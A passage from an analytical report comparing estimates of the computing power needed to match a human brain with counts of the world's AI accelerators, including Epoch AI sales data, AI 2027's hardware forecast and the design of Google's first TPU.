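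The range is also less certain than the multiplication makes it look. Carlsmith started with one operation per spike and allowed a hundredfold margin for whatever that might leave out. He called the choice of low and high values unprincipled. The central figure of 10^15 is the midpoint of this range on a logarithmic scale, and also his best guess for one fairly brain-like type of model.

### What happens inside a neuron

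A model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but most models update every neuron many times a second whether it fires or not, which can make up the difference. The cost depends on the model:

| Model of one neuron | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
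| Eugene Izhikevich's two-equation model, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | About 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the currents through the cell's membrane, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | About 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a cortical neuron, updated every millisecond | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed physical model of a cortical neuron | Very roughly 10^13 | Very roughly 10^24 |

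Carlsmith based his high estimate on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, though he expected many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. Izhikevich argued that his model reproduces the same kinds of firing with about a hundredth of the computation.

The main reason to doubt these simple models is that they treat a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, as plain wires. Real dendrites can produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings in live animals, the dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

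Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy before he led Anthropic, suggested that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computing they can add. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one non-linear step, such as a threshold, that takes 10 operations. The total is 1,010 operations. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results in the same way, the total is 1,120. A neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, so even with the most branches possible it takes only about 11 times as many operations as the simple model.

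This argument works for a model that already counts operations for every input at every time step, but it is much weaker for an estimate that counts them only for spikes. If 100 or 1,000 branches each need an update every millisecond, a model of the second kind could need 100 or 1,000 times as many operations.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues produced striking evidence that a single neuron's computation is complicated. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each to do it accurately. When they removed the NMDA receptor currents from the model, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The seven-layer network performs about 2 × 10^10 operations a second, so an H100 at 30 per cent utilisation could run about 30,000 of these neurons.

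Carlsmith gave the result limited weight. The researchers who built the network thought a smaller one might work, and the network may have predicted voltages and individual spikes more precisely than the brain needs. It also imitated a simulated neuron rather than a real one. More fundamentally, a system that takes a lot of computing to predict may not do much useful computing itself. A hurricane is an example, since forecasters need a supercomputer to predict it.

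Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a real cortical neuron a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task.

Counting components can also produce a figure that is far too high. Nvidia's V100, an older data-centre chip, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 operations a second, but the chip actually performs about 10^14. Neurons may be similarly redundant, since about ten variables can describe much of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith found such reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than the reasons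 for a higher one, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from machines that see and listen

The functional method estimates the computing power a machine needs to do the same job as part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec's retina calculation is the classic example. Its weakness is that it covers only edge and motion detection, while the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to different levels of light.

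By 2020 researchers had trained neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. Carlsmith calculated that one such network, based on salamander cells, needed about 10^7 operations a second per cell, and another, based on primate cells, about 10^8. Moravec had estimated 1,000 per cell. A human retina has about a million of these output cells, so at the networks' rates the whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second.

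The whole brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Scaling up the retina estimates by these ratios gives 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second for the brain using the new networks, and 10^12 to 10^15 using Moravec's figure.

The higher range depends heavily on how many cells are assumed to share one network's operations. Most of the salamander network's operations are in its first layer, so it needs about 2 × 10^10 operations a second whether it predicts the spikes of one cell or 2,500. Carlsmith divided that figure by 2,500 cells. The actual experiments covered 5 to 15 cells, and dividing by ten would make the estimate for the brain about 200 times higher. These networks were also built to predict spikes accurately, not to use few operations, so they are weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 operations a second.

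The same method can start from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, matched people's accuracy on a standard test and used about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 operations a second. The estimate for the brain is then:

> brain = 10^10 × extra computing needed for fully human-level recognition ÷ share of the brain doing the same job

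For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that full human ability would take 100 times as much computing and that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. His low and high assumptions give a wider range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith admitted that both assumptions were largely made up. The classifiers of the time failed on unusual photographs that people found easy, and the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning. A program that located several objects in an image, instead of naming one, used 300 times as many operations. It isn't clear that the share of the brain doing "the same job" has a true value, and Carlsmith compared the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

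The engineer Eric Drexler applied the method to language in 2019 and got lower figures. A speech recogniser that approached or exceeded human accuracy needed about 10^9 operations a second. If speech recognition takes at least 0.1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain is worth at most 10^12. Google's translation system needed 10^11 to translate a sentence a second, which gives 10^13 for the whole brain if translation takes 1 per cent of it, as Drexler assumed. He concluded that a machine running at 10^15 probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. His method still requires guessing what share of the brain a task uses, but not how complicated a neuron is.

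### Landauer's limit

The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. The amount depends on temperature, which is about 310 kelvin in the brain, and on Boltzmann's constant, *k*, which relates temperature to energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so:

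> minimum energy per bit = k × temperature × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3 × 10^-21 joules
>
> most bits erased per second = 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21

Converting bits into FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. If each operation erases only one bit, the ceiling is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases at least eight bits and lowers the ceiling to about 10^21. The digital circuits that perform 8-bit multiplication erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^19.

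But the brain may not perform anything like these operations. In theory, a computer can erase almost no information if it saves enough to run each step backwards, which takes a manageable amount of extra time and memory. Carlsmith explained the problem by adding mortar to his analogy of counting the bricks in an old bridge. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders used at most 100,000 pounds. If they built the bridge of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but if they built it of steel, the amount of mortar doesn't show how many bricks a replacement would need.

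Setting a ceiling for the brain requires assuming that each useful step in its computing erases at least one bit, or gives off at least as much energy as erasing one would, and that one FLOP can reproduce the step. The brain's heavy use of energy makes this plausible. A typical spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Each molecule of ATP, which fuels cells, releases about 36 times that minimum, and the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the ceiling below 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

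Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain was very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second. He was most persuaded by an argument about how much energy the brain's parts waste, which is about as strong without Landauer's principle.

### Inferring computing from communication

The communication method estimates how much data the brain moves and infers how much computing would go with it. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain sends 10^9 bytes a second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 chip sends about 300 times the long-distance figure to other chips and exchanges about ten times the nearby figure with its own memory. If the chip is also at least as good as the brain at computing, its 10^14 FLOP/s is enough.

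That condition is far from certain. The V100 uses 15 times as much power as the brain. On a simple count of synapses, it would take thousands of V100s to hold the brain's memory, so a comparison based on memory would give a much higher figure.

AI Impacts instead looked at eight supercomputers and found that they performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Applying that ratio to its TEPS estimate for the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers chose to build those machines, and it has changed as chips have changed. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate and gave both little weight.

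### Higher and lower figures

Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 is needed. Both are personal judgements, and neither indicates how far below 10^15 the minimum might be.

In an essay on hardware requirements, Steven Byrnes argued that one gaming graphics card would probably be plenty for human-level AI. He puts the brain at 10^14 operations per second at most. He thinks that at most 10^14 spikes reach the brain's synapses each second, a tenth of Carlsmith's high figure, and that simple logic may be enough to handle them. He also guessed that running OpenAI's GPT-3 twice takes about a tenth of the operations that the brain's language areas perform in 0.3 seconds, for a vaguely comparable amount of useful thinking. This comparison uses the functional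 method again, and it is again hard to decide what counts as the same job.

A graphics card might need far more than 10^14 operations a second to run a copy of the brain's network. The card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrices, where every entry takes part in the calculation, but each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. If a dense matrix needed ten entries for every real connection and the card processed it 100 times a second, 10^14 synapses would require 10^17 operations a second. Byrnes replies that a programmer need not copy the network. For example, the cortex contains small columns of about 100 neurons, and a program could reproduce what a column does without modelling each cell. But nobody knows what a column does, so how many fewer operations this would take is a guess.

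The highest estimates come from people who want to copy the brain in detail. Anders Sandberg, who had challenged Moravec's estimate in 1998, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain, meaning to run a working model of its internal processes. They estimated that modelling the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Including the electrical behaviour within each cell would raise that to 10^22, adding the cell's metabolism would raise it to 10^25, and modelling the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

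These numbers are also rough. Carlsmith noticed that the 10^18 figure doesn't match the method used for the others. That method would multiply 10^15 components by 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10^19. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, whose attendees were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, the consensus was that a successful emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism.

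The table puts the estimates in order of their lowest value and shows how many H100s would match one brain at 30 per cent utilisation:

| Estimate | Basis | FLOP/s for one brain | H100s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Speech recognition and translation | 10^12 to 10^13, with 10^15 probably enough | 0.002 to 0.02, with 1.7 probably enough |
| Moravec's retina figure, rescaled | Edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 | 0.002 to 1.7 |
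| Mechanistic method | Spikes, synapses and simple neuron models | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.02 to 170 |
| Visual cortex | Image classification | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 0.02 to 500 |
| Byrnes | At most 10^14 spikes through synapses a second | 10^14 or less | 0.2 or less |
| Christiano's comparison | Communication in a V100 | 10^14 or less | 0.2 or less |
| AI Impacts | Communication in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 17 to 500 |
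| Retinal networks | Predicting the retina's spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | 17 to 170,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulating spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,700 |
| Limit method | Energy needed to erase bits | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | At most 17,000 to 12 million |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | A deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 3.4 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulating electrical behaviour within cells | 10^22 | 17 million |
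| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulating metabolism as well | 10^25 | 17 billion |

### Which disagreements are about neurons

Experiments could settle some of these differences. Better recordings could show whether the average neuron fires once every ten seconds or ten times a second, a difference that changes the synapse estimate a hundredfold. Experiments on dendrites could show whether the detail Beniaguev and colleagues found is computing that the brain uses or something it could do without. How the brain learns is also a factual question, but a much harder one.

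Other differences would remain even if neuroscientists knew everything about neurons, because people may mean different things by the brain's FLOP/s. Carlsmith separated several of these meanings. One is the least computing that could perform the brain's tasks by any method. This depends on the best possible algorithms, which nobody knows. Another is the computing needed to perform the tasks in a brain-like way, but there is no obvious point at which a program becomes brain-like enough. A program might copy only the division of work between the two hemispheres, or every synapse.

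A forecaster may care more about how much computing is needed by a system that people could actually find through training and engineering. That figure could be well above the theoretical minimum, and estimating it requires a theory of what training can produce. Others want a rating for the brain like the one on a chip's data sheet. A sound method of rating should give a V100 chip its real speed of 10^14 operations per second, but counting its transistors gives a figure that is off by a factor of 200,000.

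Drexler, Sandberg and Bostrom could therefore all be right, because a machine might transcribe speech as well as a person with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to emulate the cells that a person uses to do it. Byrnes disagrees with Carlsmith partly about a fact, the number of spikes, but his case for a low figure also assumes that the program can work differently from the brain.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is more relevant for estimating how much human-level work AI hardware might support, because doing that work doesn't require simulating a brain's metabolism. The five largest AI developers' 1.8 million brain-equivalents of research computing could run only 1,800 brain emulations if each needed 10^18 FLOP/s. If an emulation needed 10^22 FLOP/s, they could run one at about a fifth of real-time speed.

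## Counting the world's computers in brains: AI Impacts in 2015 and Epoch AI in 2026

Researchers estimate the world's computing power from what people spend on computers or from what chip makers sell, because nobody measures it directly. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* uses spending to estimate that all the world's computers had a combined capacity of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. Epoch AI's more recent counts use sales and cover only AI accelerators.

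### Spending divided by price

The spending method divides a year's hardware purchases by the price of a unit of speed, then multiplies by the number of years a machine stays in service. A gigaFLOP/s is 10^9 FLOP/s:

> world total = yearly spending ÷ price per gigaFLOP/s × years in service
>
> low: $300 billion ÷ $3 × 3 = 3 × 10^11 gigaFLOP/s = 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s
>
> high: $1,500 billion ÷ $3 × 3 = 1.5 × 10^12 gigaFLOP/s = 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

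The fivefold range comes from the spending figures. The market research firm Statista put hardware spending at $418 billion for 2012 in one series and $987 billion for 2013 in another, and AI Impacts could not tell why the two differed so much. AI Impacts used the lowest price it had found in April 2015 and assumed three years of service.

Some of these simplifications make the total too high. Spending was probably growing, so people bought less in the two earlier years than in 2015, and much of the money went on machines that gave less speed per dollar than the best available. Others make it too low, since some machines last longer than three years and prices had fallen a little by early 2016. AI Impacts guessed that correcting for all this would lower the total by less than a factor of four, which put the low end at 7.5 × 10^19. It then raised the low end to 2 × 10^20, because an earlier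 inventory had found that much computing already existed in 2007.

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López compiled that inventory, which covered 60 kinds of information technology from 1986 to 2007. They estimated that the world's computers could perform 7.3 × 10^14 instructions a second in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. If one instruction counts as one operation, and one brain as the central figure of 10^15 operations a second, then all those computers running at full speed were equivalent to less than one brain in 1986, about 22 in 1993, 1,800 in 2000 and nearly 200,000 in 2007.

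Most of the computing capacity in the 2007 total could not have run an AI researcher's program. Hilbert and López found that application-specific chips, which are built for particular jobs such as drawing graphics, had 32 times the capacity of general-purpose computers. The general-purpose computers had about 6,000 brains' worth of capacity.

### A price that was probably too high

The 2015 total fits badly with the inventory. It implies that world computing grew by between 0 and 25 per cent a year after 2007, whereas Hilbert and López had found growth of 61 per cent a year in general-purpose computing and 86 per cent in application-specific computing. AI Impacts found this slowdown surprising and suggested that hardware prices were falling more slowly or that people had cut their spending.

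A simpler explanation is that $3 per gigaFLOP/s was too high a price. The graphics card that Hall described in 2009 cost about $500 and performed about two trillion operations a second, or $0.25 per gigaFLOP/s of peak speed. At that price, the spending of 2015 would have bought twelve times as much computing, and the world total would have been 3.6 × 10^21 to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts also used the price to reject a higher estimate. In 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik had extended Hilbert and López's figures and guessed that the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s at full capacity. AI Impacts argued that, at $3 per gigaFLOP/s, even the low end would cost about 13 per cent of everything the world produces in a year. At $0.25 it would cost about 1 per cent, which is believable. Most spending did not go on graphics cards, so the true total for 2015 is probably below Naik's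 range, but it could well be several times higher than AI Impacts' estimate. AI Impacts has since marked that estimate as out of date and possibly inaccurate even for 2015.

The conversion into brains adds a much larger uncertainty. AI Impacts knew of estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s for one brain, with a median of 10^18, and divided the peak speed of the world's hardware by them:

| FLOP/s for one brain | Brains in the world's computers, end of 2015, at peak speed | At 30 per cent utilisation |
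|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (AI Impacts' lowest) | 7 million to 50 million | 2 million to 15 million |
| 10^15 (central figure) | 200,000 to 1.5 million | 60,000 to 450,000 |
| 10^18 (AI Impacts' median) | 200 to 1,500 | 60 to 450 |
| 10^25 (AI Impacts' highest) | Far less than one | Far less than one |

The median of 10^18 equals Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for emulating the brain's spiking neurons, so the range of 200 to 1,500 is closer to the number of brains the hardware could have emulated than to the amount of human-level work it could have done.

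### Graphics chips in 2023

About seven years later, AI Impacts counted only graphics processors and Google's TPUs. *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) multiplies consulting firms' estimates of each year's spending on graphics processors by the speed a dollar bought that year. It then removes the chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of six years. The result is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21. Nearly all of this is 32-bit arithmetic, because TPUs, which AI Impacts rated at 16 bits, make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

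At 30 per cent utilisation, 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s is about 1.2 million brains on the central figure. But the great majority of this computing was in personal computers and other consumer devices, which AI researchers could not have combined into anything like a supercomputer. Epoch AI's sales data, which begin in 2022, add up to about 400,000 H100e by the end of March 2023. At the H100's 32-bit speed of 67 teraFLOP/s, that many chips would perform 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the AI Impacts total. Older accelerators in AI data centres would add to this, but the share would still be small.

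### Counting AI chips from their sales

Epoch AI counts accelerators one model at a time. Its first total, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) across chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI published the total on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice New York City's average consumption.

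Nvidia accounts for most of the total and publishes the most useful figures. Its revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and divides each model's share by its price. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, about $23.3 billion of B300 sales at $43,000 a chip gives 541,000 chips. Each B300 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, so those chips equal 1.37 million H100e.

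Nvidia also disclosed that through October 2025 it had shipped about 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's January data showed 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.5 million Blackwell chips for roughly the same period, so the revenue method's estimates were within about a sixth of Nvidia's figures.

The other designers reveal less. Epoch AI infers Google's TPU numbers largely from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, and is least confident about Amazon's Trainium. In most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. Leaving out smaller chip makers lowers the count, and including worn-out chips raises it, but neither matters much yet. About 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year.

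The number of chips running is harder to establish than the number sold. Epoch AI's figure of 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 is the total that designers had sold three months earlier. Assuming a six-month delay between sale and installation would lower it to 12 million. The shorter delay seems the better guess for that date, because the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks.

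> 16 million H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × 30 per cent = 9.5 × 10^21 operations per second

That is about 9.5 million brains at the central figure of 10^15. It is 950 million at 10^13 and 95,000 at 10^17.

The total can also be checked without relying on revenue. Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company announcements to identify data centres containing 5.2 million operating H100e by 31 March 2026, compared with its estimate of 20.2 million worldwide. By 3 December its database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's running AI computing, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. This evidence confirms that a large part of the hardware exists and is switched on, but it doesn't confirm the whole total.

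Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. The five leading AI developers used less than half of the total. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

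### How fast the total is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, doubling every seven months. It fitted this trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The data include 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and quarterly sales grew about six times a year.

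Growth since then has been slower. Epoch AI found in an October 2026 update that quarterly sales had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Shipments to Google showed no such lull. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e of computing. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter and about two and a half times as much as a year earlier.

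At these rates, the total sold would reach roughly 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 13 million H100e sold in 2025, they will add about 33 million to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Multiplying that 20 million by 2.6, the latest annual growth in total capacity, gives 52 million. With the same growth, the number running would rise from 16 million to about 42 million, or 25 million brains on the central figure.

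### Why the 2015 and 2025 totals can't be divided

The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 had a combined peak of 3.2 × 10^22 operations per second. Dividing this by the AI Impacts range for 2015 suggests world computing grew 21- to 160-fold in ten years, but the two totals measure different things.

One difference between the estimates is precision. The recent total counts 8-bit operations, whereas the spending method used the price of FLOP/s, which in 2015 normally meant 32-bit or 64-bit operations. An H100 performs 30 times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones. At its 32-bit speed, 16 million H100e would perform 1.1 × 10^21 operations per second, which is within the range for 2015 and suggests no clear growth.

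The two totals also cover different computers. AI Impacts tried to include every computer in the world, while the recent total leaves out every phone, laptop and games console. At 32-bit precision, the graphics chips of early 2023 had nearly four times the capacity of the AI fleet of late 2025. To measure how much the world's computing has grown, one would have to add all those consumer devices to the recent total.

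AI research does benefit from lower precision, because neural networks that once needed 32-bit numbers now run on 8-bit ones. A fair comparison would therefore count only accelerators in both years, each at the precision AI work used at the time. Nobody has made that count for 2015. The longest consistent series is Epoch AI's, in which cumulative sales rose from about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 to 20 million at the end of 2025.

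### Starting from electricity

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates a world total from electricity rather than sales figures. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they control, and Sharma asks how much machine thinking each level of energy could support.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. Sharma divides this by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other overheads, assumes that AI work took 5 to 30 per cent of what remained, and takes 10^12 operations per joule as the efficiency of real workloads:

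> low: 4.7 × 10^10 ÷ 1.3 × 5 per cent × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s
>
> high: 4.7 × 10^10 ÷ 1.3 × 30 per cent × 10^12 = 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s

The sales data agree well with this estimate. Designers had sold about 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024, which at 30 per cent utilisation would deliver 4.1 × 10^21 operations per second. The agreement is some evidence for the estimate because the two methods share almost no inputs, but only moderate evidence because the AI share of electricity was a guess with a sixfold range.

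Sharma uses a central figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for one brain, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and reports 10^5 to 10^7 brain-equivalents for 2024. This report's central figure is ten times lower, at 10^15 FLOP/s, so the same computing equals 1.8 million to 11 million brains. The efficiency figure already accounts for idle and inefficient hardware, so these counts need no further reduction for utilisation.

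Sharma expects 10 million to 100 million brain-equivalents in 2030, when data centres may use about 945 terawatt-hours. This range is hard to derive from the paper's own central values. If 30 per cent of that electricity went to AI and efficiency did not improve, the total would be 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 2.5 million brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Reaching even 10 million would require chips several times as efficient, a larger share of the electricity for AI, or a lower estimate of the computing equivalent to one brain. The total of 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s also looks too low for 2030. Judging by the chip sales described above, the world will probably have about that much by the end of 2026.

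Sharma also calculates that humanity's entire energy supply could power 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s of computing, or 2 billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each. The paper concludes that physical capacity isn't what limits machine thinking today. Energy may not be the limit, but physical capacity also includes chips, and that much computing would take about 34 billion H100e at 30 per cent utilisation, some 1,700 times as many as designers had sold by the end of 2025.

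### Counting minds instead of brains

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) forecasts the population of AI systems that people might regard as individuals. Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, looks for five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits, but not all, to count as a digital mind, and it need not be conscious.

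The forecast combines two approaches. One predicts how many people or firms will adopt each possible use of digital minds, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and replacements for office workers. The other projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes what share of it will go to digital minds, and converts that share into a number of individuals. Together they suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, though Shiller says a 95 per cent interval would span several orders of magnitude.

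Shiller expects demand to limit the number of minds more than computing does. The sales figures make this plausible even if each mind needs as much computing as a brain. Using the central figure, running 300 million minds all day would take about 500 million H100e, roughly ten times what designers will have sold by the end of 2026. The stock would reach that size in about two and a half years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, although growth that fast may not last.

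However, Shiller counts digital minds by the roles they fill for people, not in brain-equivalents. One model on one group of chips that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred users counts as a hundred minds, though most of those friends would be idle most of the time. The number of digital minds could therefore rise far above the number of brain-equivalents, or stay far below it if people don't want AI companions.

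### The forecast of 100 million H100e

In April 2025, AI 2027's hardware forecast projected that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027. It multiplied a 1.35-fold yearly increase in chip efficiency per unit area of silicon by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the area produced, for growth of about 2.25 times a year. In this forecast, advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory would limit production.

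The table compares the forecast with cumulative sales. Its brain counts use the central figure and 30 per cent utilisation, and assume that every chip is running:

| End of year | AI 2027 (H100e) | Brains | Epoch AI sales data (H100e) | Brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 2.4 million | 1.6 million | 0.9 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5 million | 6.9 million | 4.1 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 11 million | 20 million | 12 million |
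| 2026 | 40 million | 24 million | About 52 million if growth continues | 31 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 59 million | | |

AI 2027's figures for 2023 and 2024 were estimates of the recent past, and they look too high, though the sales data leave out some older chips. The actual stock then overtook the forecast during 2025, when it roughly tripled instead of doubling. The two counts define an H100e in nearly the same way, but AI 2027 ignores chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's processing performance, which make up only a small part of recent sales.

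The forecast was right about memory, which Epoch AI describes as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025, but it underestimated how much companies would spend. It assumed $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion within the year.

If total sales reach 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, designers will need to sell another 48 million in 2027 to meet the forecast. That is about one and a half times their likely sales for 2026, and quarterly sales have been growing faster than that. Having 100 million H100e running by the end of 2027 would be harder, because the running stock would have to grow 2.4-fold in a year, close to its present growth rate.

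## Tensor processors, GPUs and neuromorphic chips: what specialised hardware adds

The world's stock of H100e grows partly because companies buy more chips and partly because each chip does more arithmetic. In the third quarter of 2026, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled while the number of chips rose about 65 per cent, according to Epoch AI, because newer, faster models made up a larger share. Designers get more arithmetic from the same silicon and power by fitting more multiply-add units on a chip, cutting back the circuits that control them and using fewer bits for each number. Using fewer bits complicates a count of brains because it raises the count even though each operation does less.

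### Google's first TPU

Google began work on the TPU after a projection in 2013 suggested that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force it to double its data centres. Google designed, built and installed the chip in 15 months, and has run it in its data centres since 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains how the chip works and compares it with ordinary processors of the same period.

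A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. Reading numbers from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic itself, so the TPU reads each number once and uses it many times. Its core is a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. Inputs then enter from the left edge. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the total from the unit above, hands the new total down and hands the input on to its right-hand neighbour. Finished sums of 256 products come out at the bottom. Engineers call this a systolic array, after the heartbeat, because data moves through it in regular pulses. Once the grid is full, every unit works on every tick of the clock:

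> peak speed = 256 × 256 units × 2 operations × 700 million ticks per second = 92 trillion operations per second

General-purpose processors also devote a lot of silicon to predicting the next instruction, reordering work and keeping recent data nearby. The TPU does none of this, and its control logic takes up 2 per cent of the chip. Using small whole numbers saves more space, as well as energy. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an 8-bit integer addition can take a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area.

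Jouppi and colleagues timed six networks that represented 95 per cent of the demand for neural-network inference in Google's data centres. The TPU was 15 to 29 times as fast as an Intel Haswell server processor and 13 to 15 times as fast as one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card. The lower figure in each range is an average that counts the six networks equally, and the higher one is weighted by how much each network is used. The K80 used floating-point numbers, so part of the TPU's lead over it came from using numbers with fewer bits.

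The paper's headline figure of 30 to 80 times as much work per watt leaves out the ordinary processors that every TPU server also needs. Even with those included, a TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as a Haswell server and 14 to 16 times as much as a K80 server, which are large gains for a chip that Google designed in a hurry.

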